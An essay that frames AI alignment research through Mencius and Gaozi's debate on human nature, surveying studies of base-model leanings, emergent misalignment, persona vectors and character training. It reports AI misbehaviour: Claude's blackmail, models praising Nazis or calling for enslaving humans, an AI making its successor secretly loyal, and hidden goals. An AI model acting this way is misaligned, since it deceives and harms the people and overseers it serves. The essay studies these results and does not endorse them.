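The carved willow and the channelled water are Gaozi's images, and the dammed water and the sprout are Mencius's. Mencius used the dam to explain how people become bad, but with a language model the developers may be the ones holding the water uphill. If a base model leans toward something worse than they want, the well-behaved assistant corresponds to the water on the hill. The table uses the image in this sense, and every column assumes that the developers want a good assistant.

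| What to measure | Carved willow | Channelled water | Dammed water | Sprout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | A lot, for each feature | Little | A lot, and more the further it goes against the lean | Little, given decent conditions |
| Damage to other abilities | Likely | None | Possible while the dam stands | None, unless the trainer forces the pace |
| Are good and bad equally easy to produce? | Yes | Yes | No, bad is easier | No, good is easier |
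| When the pressure stops | The shape stays | The water keeps to its channel until someone digs another | The water runs back down | Growth continues in good soil and fails in bad |
| Spread to new situations | As far as the carving went | As far as the channel runs | Fails wherever the dam has a gap | Wide, once the plant has grown |

The amount of training a model needs can't settle much by itself about whose image fits better. If a few hundred examples turned a base model into a kind assistant, Mencius could say that kindness was already sprouting in it, and Gaozi could say that the model was like water and had only needed a channel. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to find out whether a few hundred bad examples would have made the same model unkind just as easily. Mencius's prediction is also uncertain, since his readers disagree about how much teaching he thought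 people needed.

Damage is easier to test, by giving the model the same mathematics or programming problems before and after post-training. Lower scores afterward would support Mencius's charge that Gaozi's carver does violence to the wood, but only weakly, because a clumsy farmer also kills seedlings that would have grown. Unchanged scores wouldn't show that Mencius was right either, because Gaozi's water runs east or west without harm.

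It is harder to say when "the pressure stops" for a model than for a river. An instruction at the start of a conversation works like a dam, because the model goes back to its usual behaviour when someone removes the instruction. A filter that blocks bad answers works the same way. Post-training is more like carving a cup, because it changes the numbers inside the model, and these keep their new values when the training ends. But its influence can still fail if someone trains the model further on something else, or in a kind of situation that post-training never covered. Two accounts of such failures fit the dam better than the cup. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude resorted to blackmail because post-training hadn't covered that kind of situation, and Laukkonen and colleagues write that alignment can sometimes be a "fragile layer" that the effects of pretraining override.

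Developers care how far a trained value spreads because they can't write a rule for everything a user might ask, which is the Cosmos Institute's explanation for why AI companies cultivate tendencies in their models. Mencius says in 2A6, quoted in *Mengzi vs. Xunzi On Human Nature* (Maden 2023), that people who fully develop their sprouts can care for everyone within the Four Seas, while people who don't can't even look after their parents. So a Mencian should expect a well-grown virtue to spread widely and a neglected one to spread very little, like King Xuan's pity, which extended only to an ox.

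A fair test of the sprout image would train a model on one narrow kind of good behaviour and then try it on something quite different. Training on a broad range of examples would show little, because the model could handle most new situations by relying on similar examples, even if its values had been carved into it. The test should also include a model trained on bad behaviour. If narrow training in cruelty or carelessness spread just as widely, the spread would reflect how models learn and would not be evidence that goodness in particular was sprouting.

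### A lean and a push

A little arithmetic shows how the images differ. *Aligning language models with human preferences* treats alignment as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and information about human preferences revises them. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

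log-odds of good behaviour = lean + push

The odds are the probability of good behaviour divided by the probability of bad, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean good behaviour is more likely than bad. The lean is the base model's starting point, and the push is whatever training or instructions add. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

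| | No push | Push of +2 | Push of −2 | After the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of 0 | 50% good | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Lean of +1.5 | 82% good | 97% | 38% | 82% |
| Lean of 0, and the push stays in | 50% good | 88% | 12% | 88% or 12% |

In the top row, equal pushes have equal and opposite effects, as Gaozi thought, though the channel in his image would remain after the digging stopped. The middle row corresponds to Mencius's water. Under a push of −2 the model behaves badly most of the time, and an observer who saw it only then would conclude that it leaned bad, just as visitors to Ox Mountain conclude that it never had trees. When the push ends, the model goes back to behaving well 82% of the time. The bottom row corresponds to the carved cup, because the model keeps the lean that the push gave it.

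The percentage-point changes in the middle row are also a misleading measure of effort. The good push raises good behaviour by 15 percentage points and the bad push lowers it by 44, which makes the model with a good lean look much easier to corrupt than to improve, because it started near the top and had little room to rise. It is better to compare how hard a push it takes to reach two fixed targets. Getting this model to behave well 90% of the time takes a push of about +0.7, and getting it to behave badly 90% of the time takes about −3.7, roughly five times as much. For a model with no lean, each target takes a push of about 2.2.

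Real training may well fall between the water and wood images, with part of the push lasting. If half of a −2 push lasted in a model that leaned +1.5, its new lean would be +0.5 and it would behave well 62% of the time. A single number is still too simple, since a model might lean toward honesty about facts but toward flattery about a user's poems. An experimenter would need to measure each lean separately.

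### Two shortcuts that fail

Even if post-training imposed an assistant's values, they may be hard to remove. In Gaozi's own image, the cup never turns back into a tree, and breaking it only gives you broken wood. In the bottom row of the table, none of the model's lean toward good came from its original nature, yet it stayed at 88% after the push ended, and returning it to an even chance would take a push as strong as the first.

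Developers have one advantage over cup-makers, because they can keep a copy of the base model and start again from it. This is like having a fresh tree, and it doesn't change the assistant they already trained. Someone who has only that assistant can't return to the base model and has to modify the assistant instead.

Conversely, values that post-training merely drew out need not be hard to lose. Ox Mountain's trees belonged to the mountain, and it still ended up bare. A strong enough push will outweigh any lean if its effect lasts. If the model that leaned +1.5 kept the full effect of a −4 push, it would behave well only about 8% of the time.

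Values that are easy to draw out may even be less likely to last. If very little training brings out a model's kindness, cruelty and flattery may be just as easy to bring out, because the model has read most of what people write. A researcher has to train copies of the base model in opposite directions to find out where an assistant's values came from, and keep training the finished assistant to find out how long they will last.

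## Does a pretrained model lean before its character is trained?

If a base model were like Gaozi's whirling water, it would have no lean until post-training gave it one. To find out, researchers have to measure the base model itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measure what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when told to act as a particular persona. A persona is a character the model has learned to simulate from its training text, and in this study it is an AI.

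Base models continue documents, so Tice and colleagues write a document that begins by telling the model it is an artificial intelligence. The document describes a situation, lists two actions as A and B, and stops where the answer's letter belongs. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it share the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The letter the model supplies shows which action it predicts is more likely for an AI.

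### Four models with different reading

The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and varied the text about AI in each one's training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in midtraining, a last stage of pretraining that uses better text and, in this study, some multiple-choice questions.

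The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove almost everything that mentioned AI, about 9% of the collection, and replaced it with other web text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary web text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. AIs facing high-stakes decisions behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

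Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 4,174 test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. The invented documents describe situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 come from the textbook and have no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads to situations the documents don't describe.

| What the base model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
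|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without talk of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model can therefore lean strongly before post-training begins, and its lean depends on what it has read.

Ordinary web text, however, produced hardly any lean on the matched questions. The model trained on it scored 45%, while random answers would score 50%. In the log-odds of the previous section, where zero means an even chance of good behaviour, that is +0.2, against +2.3 for the model that read about well-behaved AIs. This looks like Gaozi's water, but a score near 50% may also mean that the model is barely responding to the question. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, and the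 ordinary model had the strongest tendency of this kind among the four.

The model trained on almost no text about AI is more encouraging for Mencius. It chose the aligned action about seven times in ten, and it can't have learned to do so from stories about good AIs. It may have carried over what people usually write about people, who mostly expect one another to be honest and keep to agreements. On this test, then, training on general human writing gives a model a mild lean toward good conduct, and adding what people write about AI moves it back toward the middle. But the same model did worse than the ordinary one on a personality test for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, so its good lean, if it had one, didn't extend very far. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to chance.

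### Equal pushes in opposite directions

The invented documents push almost equally toward good and bad, with about 2,800 for each matched question in each direction. Tice and colleagues also trained versions on such documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices each model made on the matched questions, starting from the ordinary model's 45%, with the shift in log-odds in brackets.

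| When the documents came in | Well-behaved AIs | Badly behaved AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 9% (+2.1) | 51% (−0.2) |
| Midtraining only | 6% (+2.5) | 67% (−0.9) |
| The last billion tokens | 1% (+4.5) | 74% (−1.2) |

Good examples moved the model much further than bad ones every time, as Mencius would predict, but there are other possible explanations. The web has many stories about murderous computers and few about trustworthy ones, so another bad example may add little to what the model has already read. Language models also wrote the invented documents, and a well-behaved assistant may portray bad behavior unconvincingly.

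In another experiment, models were slightly easier to steer toward profit than toward fairness. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and others read about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the two policies lead to the same choice. When the policies conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

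The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite policy. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, but profit-seeking fell only from 92% to 46%. In log-odds, the charter model moved by 4.1 and the profit model by 2.6, as if the pretrained model already leaned toward profit. That lean may reflect a preference for easier rules rather than greed, since the charter is a procedure with several steps, while finding the lowest price takes one comparison. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once.

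So a base model's lean depends on the situation. It may lean toward honesty when a question is about deceiving its developers and toward the cheapest bid when it is hiring a crew.

### What identical post-training left in place

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on about two million sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and told each one that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The ordinary model still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 28% for the model trained without talk of AI and 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The improvement came with a drop of only two to four percentage points in average scores on seven tests of general ability.

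Post-training didn't always reduce misalignment. Without the instruction to be harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time before post-training and 13% after. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or abusive material, while the test covered AIs that deceive people or seek power.

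The oddest result came from the model that had read about badly behaved AIs, which finished at 21%, better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. That can't be the full explanation, because models that saw the bad examples only late finished at 42% and 43%, worse than the ordinary model. The model that finished at 21% had also started making far fewer misaligned choices early in midtraining, before post-training began, although it was still reading about bad AIs at the same rate. The researchers couldn't explain why. They trained each model only once, so the result may be due to chance.

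The differences also persisted through some harmless further training. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, the models behaved about as they had at the end of post-training. Tice and colleagues therefore saw no sign of elasticity, a trained model's tendency to move back toward its pretraining behaviour.

None of the pretraining recipes consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after narrow bad training. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

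### How far the results reach

These models are small and far behind the best current ones, and they only chose between two written options. A model that chooses the honest option in such a test might still cheat when it has tools, a deadline and a long task. Models of this size can't handle long tasks like that well enough for anyone to test this.

The invented documents also resembled the test, so good scores on the matched questions partly reflect coaching. The unmatched questions reduce this worry somewhat, but the same AI wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion, the models improved much less. A good lean learned from a story apparently doesn't carry over easily to a decision about shutdown.

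Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a language model write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, guided by a written list of values. They then tested the finished models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest and made fewer misaligned choices. Models trained on them only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on them.

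This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late changed base models the most. But their documents described situations very like those in the test questions. Such documents may work at any stage, while changing a model's general priorities may take longer. Minder and colleagues also tested their models only after post-training. At that stage, Tice and colleagues also found that good examples worked best when spread throughout pretraining, with 13% misaligned choices, compared with 24% for midtraining alone and 15% for the last billion tokens.

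The lasting effects may be weaker in commercial models. Baines and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers, led by Tomek Korbak, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after reasoning training, a stage that Tice and colleagues left out.

### Refusals, moral distinctions and politics

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even without post-training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, and supplied the first few tokens of each reply. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model tended to refuse both kinds, even a safe request for help with stopping a computer program. Of the replies to unsafe requests, 42.4% were harmful when they began with "Okay" and a comma, but only 0.2% were when they began with a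 full stop, two line breaks and "Okay".

The researchers did not change the model, so the same model could produce both the careful replies and the harmful ones. They trace the difference to its training text, in which "Okay" opens most of the worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. With the line breaks in place, the model reasons about the request before answering it. To show that such links depend on the data, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text for the last stage of pretraining and reran that stage. When replies began with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for the model trained without the replacement.

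These experiments are the best support for Gaozi's image of water that flows whichever way someone opens a channel, because the same model goes in whichever direction someone steers it. But without steering, the model goes in some directions much more often than others. That is a lean, and it also comes from the training text.

Developers can change a pretrained model's leanings by changing its pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and compares this with teaching children to steer away from danger. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), researchers added safety reflections to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks meant to draw out harmful writing succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two models trained on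 the reflections. The ordinary model didn't necessarily refuse the other 90% of attacks, since an attack can also fail because a base model wanders off the subject.

Base models also pick up moral distinctions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) inside seven base models. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity over relevant scenarios and subtracted its average over other scenarios to get a direction inside the model. For every concern in every model, Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern lay further along the direction than other posts did, though in the weakest cases only slightly more than expected by chance. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. For example, it strengthened the distinction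 for care in one Llama model and weakened all five in one Qwen model.

This shows that post-training doesn't have to create moral categories, but a model can tell care from cruelty without favouring either, as a swindler can recognise honesty without being honest. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along one of the directions, its answers to a moral questionnaire gave the corresponding concern more weight, and pushing the other way gave it less. The distinctions can therefore affect what a model says, but can strengthen or weaken a concern equally well. Mencius's sense of right and wrong, by contrast, includes approving of what is right and disapproving of what is wrong.

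Political opinions are a clearer case of leaning. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of models whose training text is public. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with 239 political statements from voting guides in seven European countries. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. Across eight policy areas, the models' positions closely matched those in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

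The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only eight policy areas, and the different collections of text agree with one another even more closely (0.96). A model's positions would therefore probably match a rival's training text nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown cause. The experiments by Tice and colleagues are better evidence that training data shapes a model's behaviour, because they changed the text and the behaviour changed.

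### Is there a neutral starting point?

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that removing the effects of post-training would not recover a value-neutral baseline, because pretraining already reflects the norms, omissions and sampling biases of its data. The evidence supports Lin about the model as a whole, but a base model need not lean on every question. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested showed little leaning either way on law and order, where most of the training text was also evenly divided. On that topic alone, Gaozi's view that nature has no initial leaning might seem right.

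Taken as a whole, though, a base model has absorbed the leanings of its training text. Gaozi's image of directionless water better fits the training algorithm, which adjusts a model toward whatever text comes next and works equally well whether the text is good or bad, a sermon or a swindler's letters.

Each of the other views in 6A6 fits better, though only in part. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs entered post-training with what Mencius would call a good nature, but researchers had put it there by adding that text. The view that some people are good by nature and others bad describes the four models well as they began post-training, and in their case we know why they differed. The view that nature can become good or bad, depending on who governs, fits best. The people who choose the training text, including developers who take web text as they find it, are in the position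 of the kings. They have more power than any king had, because a king's subjects are born before he governs them, whereas a base model has no dispositions worth the name until someone has chosen its training text.

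## Does post-training select a character or build one?

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, which is the simplest reason to think it mostly draws out what a base model already has. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant with about 1,000 selected examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style of answer to use with people.

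Other researchers also found support. Some adapted a model by training a small add-on with less than 1% as many adjustable numbers as the model. Others got good answers from an unchanged model by writing a careful prompt. Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving through extensive post-training, which would be odd if it already had the ability. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined what it meant for a model to already "have" an ability.

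Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply a definition. They measure how complex a task is, given a model, by the length of a program:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use model θ

The hypothesis says that many tasks need an enormous program on their own but only a short one when a pretrained model is available. A program may contain training examples, a small add-on or a compressed prompt, so program length can be used to compare all the earlier evidence. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. Tests covered three models on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph or roughly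 25,000 words of plain English, was enough for strong results.

These tasks concern ability and format much more than values, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues say "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. A short program also doesn't show that the behavior it draws out is good. A library's shelf number is short because the book is already on the shelf, whether the book is a manual on fraud or a treatise on ethics.

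Fine-tuning also seems to change fairly little inside a model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions trained further on sample answers. It scored how similar the two versions were at each layer, with 1 meaning the same internal arrangement. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. But a small internal change can make a large difference to how a model behaves.

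### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah extended the argument from ability to character in Anthropic's post on the persona selection model. Their first claim is that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting text about people requires tracking what they believe and want. To complete a story in which David gives his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference, for example, a base model has to represent that David secretly wants the same job. Their second claim is that post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

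Some of the evidence is behavioural. Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the paperclip-making machine is a common example in writing about AI takeover. The model seems to have filled in the secret from text about AIs in its training data.

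Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis, that tracks how much a model is behaving as an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity the other way, models seemed to stop identifying as AIs. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, so post-training didn't have to create it. In those models, it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

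*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions form. The researchers gave snapshots of the base model OLMo-3-7B two descriptions of a man called Alex, one in which he means to cause harm and one in which he is harmless. Each snapshot continued both texts, and the researchers subtracted its average internal activity for the harmless Alex from its average for the harmful one. The difference is a persona vector for evil, and adding it to the model's activity makes the model's answers more malicious.

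Usable vectors for some traits appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still worked on the fully post-trained model. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only makes it stronger or weaker.

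Their experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The post-trained model can still portray an evil character using much the same internal representation as the base model. The experiment doesn't show that post-training works by turning that character down, although the effect of the evil vector did shrink at the stage that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. The four traits studied were evil, flattery, rudeness and humour, so the experiment doesn't show whether courage or fairness forms as early. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Researchers could read the emotional content of a text from a base model's activity as well as from its post-trained version's, though post-training had rearranged how the model stored it.

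### From insecure code to a bad character

The persona selection model makes its most surprising prediction about narrow training. If a developer trains the Assistant to do one bad thing, the model should become more like the kind of character who does such things, and so behave badly elsewhere too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, had already observed this in early 2025, in the experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name:

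1. They took 6,000 coding requests and paired each with a reply that consisted only of code with a security hole, without any comment.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on these pairs. On new coding requests it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.
3. They asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each answer for harm and for coherence, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers.
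4. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some of the answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans.

With GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model, the rate was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues then varied the training. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did one trained to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that willingness to help with bad requests differs from having bad aims. The most informative model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for security holes, for instance for a class on the subject. It did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention behind the assistant's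 reply.

Anthropic explains the difference by asking what sort of character would give each reply. Someone who adds a security hole to a stranger's program unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions. Developers now use this deliberately in a method called inoculation prompting, which rewords training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. The post compares it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising real bullying would encourage more of it.

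The earlier arithmetic of leans and pushes can express this explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of 100 and a saboteur leaves one in every second program. The saboteur is then 50 times as likely to write an insecure program, so each insecure reply multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur by 50. That is a push of 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 50) toward bad behaviour. If the user has asked for a security hole, both characters supply one nearly every time, so the factor is about 1 and the push is about zero.

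Taken literally, this arithmetic predicts a much stronger effect than the experiment found. Ten insecure replies would multiply the odds by about 10 to the 17th power, and after 6,000 the model should be certain that the Assistant is a saboteur. Yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o behaved acceptably on about 80% of the ordinary questions. This may be partly because the model also learned when to act as a saboteur. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python code, as in the training examples. Anthropic also thinks it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only updating on evidence about a character.

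### Was the bad character there already?

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside the code of a small web application. The base model gave misaligned answers at a high rate, more often than the post-trained version did. The comparison is rough, because a line of code that pops up the message "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer. Still, emergent misalignment doesn't require prior post-training.

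OpenAI researchers traced the effect in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This suggests that the fine-tuning activated a type of character that GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining.

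*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stronger test. The researchers identified a small group of directions associated with the bad persona and removed them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was then 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions. Adding the group to an untouched model's activity made it misaligned without any training, and adding it more strongly had a larger effect. The directions overlap considerably with the one for the Assistant, so the researchers repeated the removal experiment with the overlap taken out first, because removing it might simply have damaged the Assistant. Misalignment was still 0.0%.

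Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training to predict, in part, how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked with the activity of base models as well as post-trained ones.

The evidence is less consistent across a wide range of models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen narrow datasets and scored them on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes may be misleading. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so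 part of its change may be a loss of competence. Qwen has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may not have reached much of the model.

Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same overall misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. If every bad fine-tune brought out the same bad character, their profiles should look more alike. Fine-tunes may instead bring out different bad characters, or mixtures of traits that don't amount to a character at all. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause. The competing explanations include a hidden bad persona, the intentions that the data imply and the training process. Nobody has tested these against each other under the same conditions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026)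 reports that the effect is also highly sensitive to details of the training data that should be irrelevant, such as the length of the answers.

Inoculation prompting also protects less completely than it first appeared to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that it often removed misaligned behaviour from standard tests but left models that misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Harmless prompts, and even prompts opposite in meaning to the inoculation prompt, sometimes triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers an explanation. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the original inoculation prompt. So asking outright for bad code during training seems to tie the behaviour to a setting, and a similar enough setting can bring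 it back.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a result that is harder to explain by asking what sort of character would write the training data. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A person reading those sequences would have no idea what sort of character wrote them. Some training data therefore changes a model's conduct through patterns that mean nothing to a human reader, and the comparison with a character in a story doesn't cover this.

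### Good behaviour spreads too

If narrow bad training can bring out a bad character, narrow good training should be able to bring out a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using Mistral-7B, a small model they had first trained to be helpful without regard for safety. At that stage, more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

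They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half about ordinary helpfulness and half about safety. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. They also removed examples that touched on a second category, such as misinformation in the training on illegal acts, so that they could test the model on something it had not seen. Even the worst of the narrow models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the model it started from.

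That is a large effect from 500 safety examples, but the training and the test are very similar. A model that learns to refuse to help with harassment has learned to refuse requests, and refusing to write false news is much the same act. The evidence for a good character would be stronger if the model also became more honest about its own mistakes or treated people more fairly.

Del Pinal and colleagues partly answered this worry by giving the models different ethics. They generated the safety examples from four written constitutions, based on judging acts by their consequences, following moral duties, cultivating virtues and obeying human authority. They then asked each model whether it would endorse statements such as that certain rules must be followed whatever the consequences. The models trained on consequences, duties and virtues largely took on the matching outlook, even after narrow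 training, while those trained on obedience did so less clearly. If the examples had only taught refusal, or called up one generic good assistant, the models should not have differed in this way.

Before any of this training, the model already agreed with questionnaire statements endorsing virtues such as courage and honesty, yet it gave unsafe answers more than nine times in ten, including answers that would help a thief. In Mencius's terms, it could recite the words for the virtues but had nothing like the shame that makes his starving traveller refuse a bowl of rice offered with insults.

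These results don't favour goodness, because the effects of narrow training spread whether the training is good or bad. We can't tell which spreads further by comparing the two studies, since Del Pinal and colleagues trained a small model that began badly, and Betley and colleagues trained a much stronger one that began well.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers also shape characters deliberately. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes character training as essential at the leading laboratories but not yet well established in academic research. The accompanying lecture, RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, covers some of the history. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers used people's ratings of an assistant's answers to train it to be helpful and harmless. They left honesty aside because they thought other methods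 would teach it better. Later that year the company introduced constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. The version Anthropic published in May 2023 borrowed from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

Under the persona selection model, developers should ask what kind of character would give each training answer, as well as whether the answer is good. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but the first is a lie, and Anthropic predicts that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

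For some desirable traits, post-training may have no suitable character to select, so developers build one first. Few people in books are calm about being switched off, work alongside many copies of themselves or live comfortably without lasting memory. Anthropic therefore recommends adding such characters to the training text, as Tice and colleagues did with their well-behaved AIs. It also describes Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, which post-training then draws out.

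Minder and colleagues doubt that there is a single existing character for post-training to select, even for ordinary traits. On the view they discuss, post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas. Its values come from those fragments and may include some the developers never intended. The Assistant could then be polite like a librarian and boastful like a salesman, even if no one in the training text was both.

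### What post-training may add

The best evidence for building comes from tasks on which a little training isn't enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that base models could perform strongly on their three tasks, but that reaching full performance often took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-trained versions needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter to reach the same performance. This partly supports critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The base model made the performance possible, but post-training supplied a great deal of information about how to get it.

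Anthropic acknowledges that experiments on individual skills give mixed evidence about whether post-training can create new abilities. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which fits the view that post-training can only bring out existing abilities. In another, small pretrained models learned to solve difficult chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. If post-training can create skills, it may also be able to create goals.

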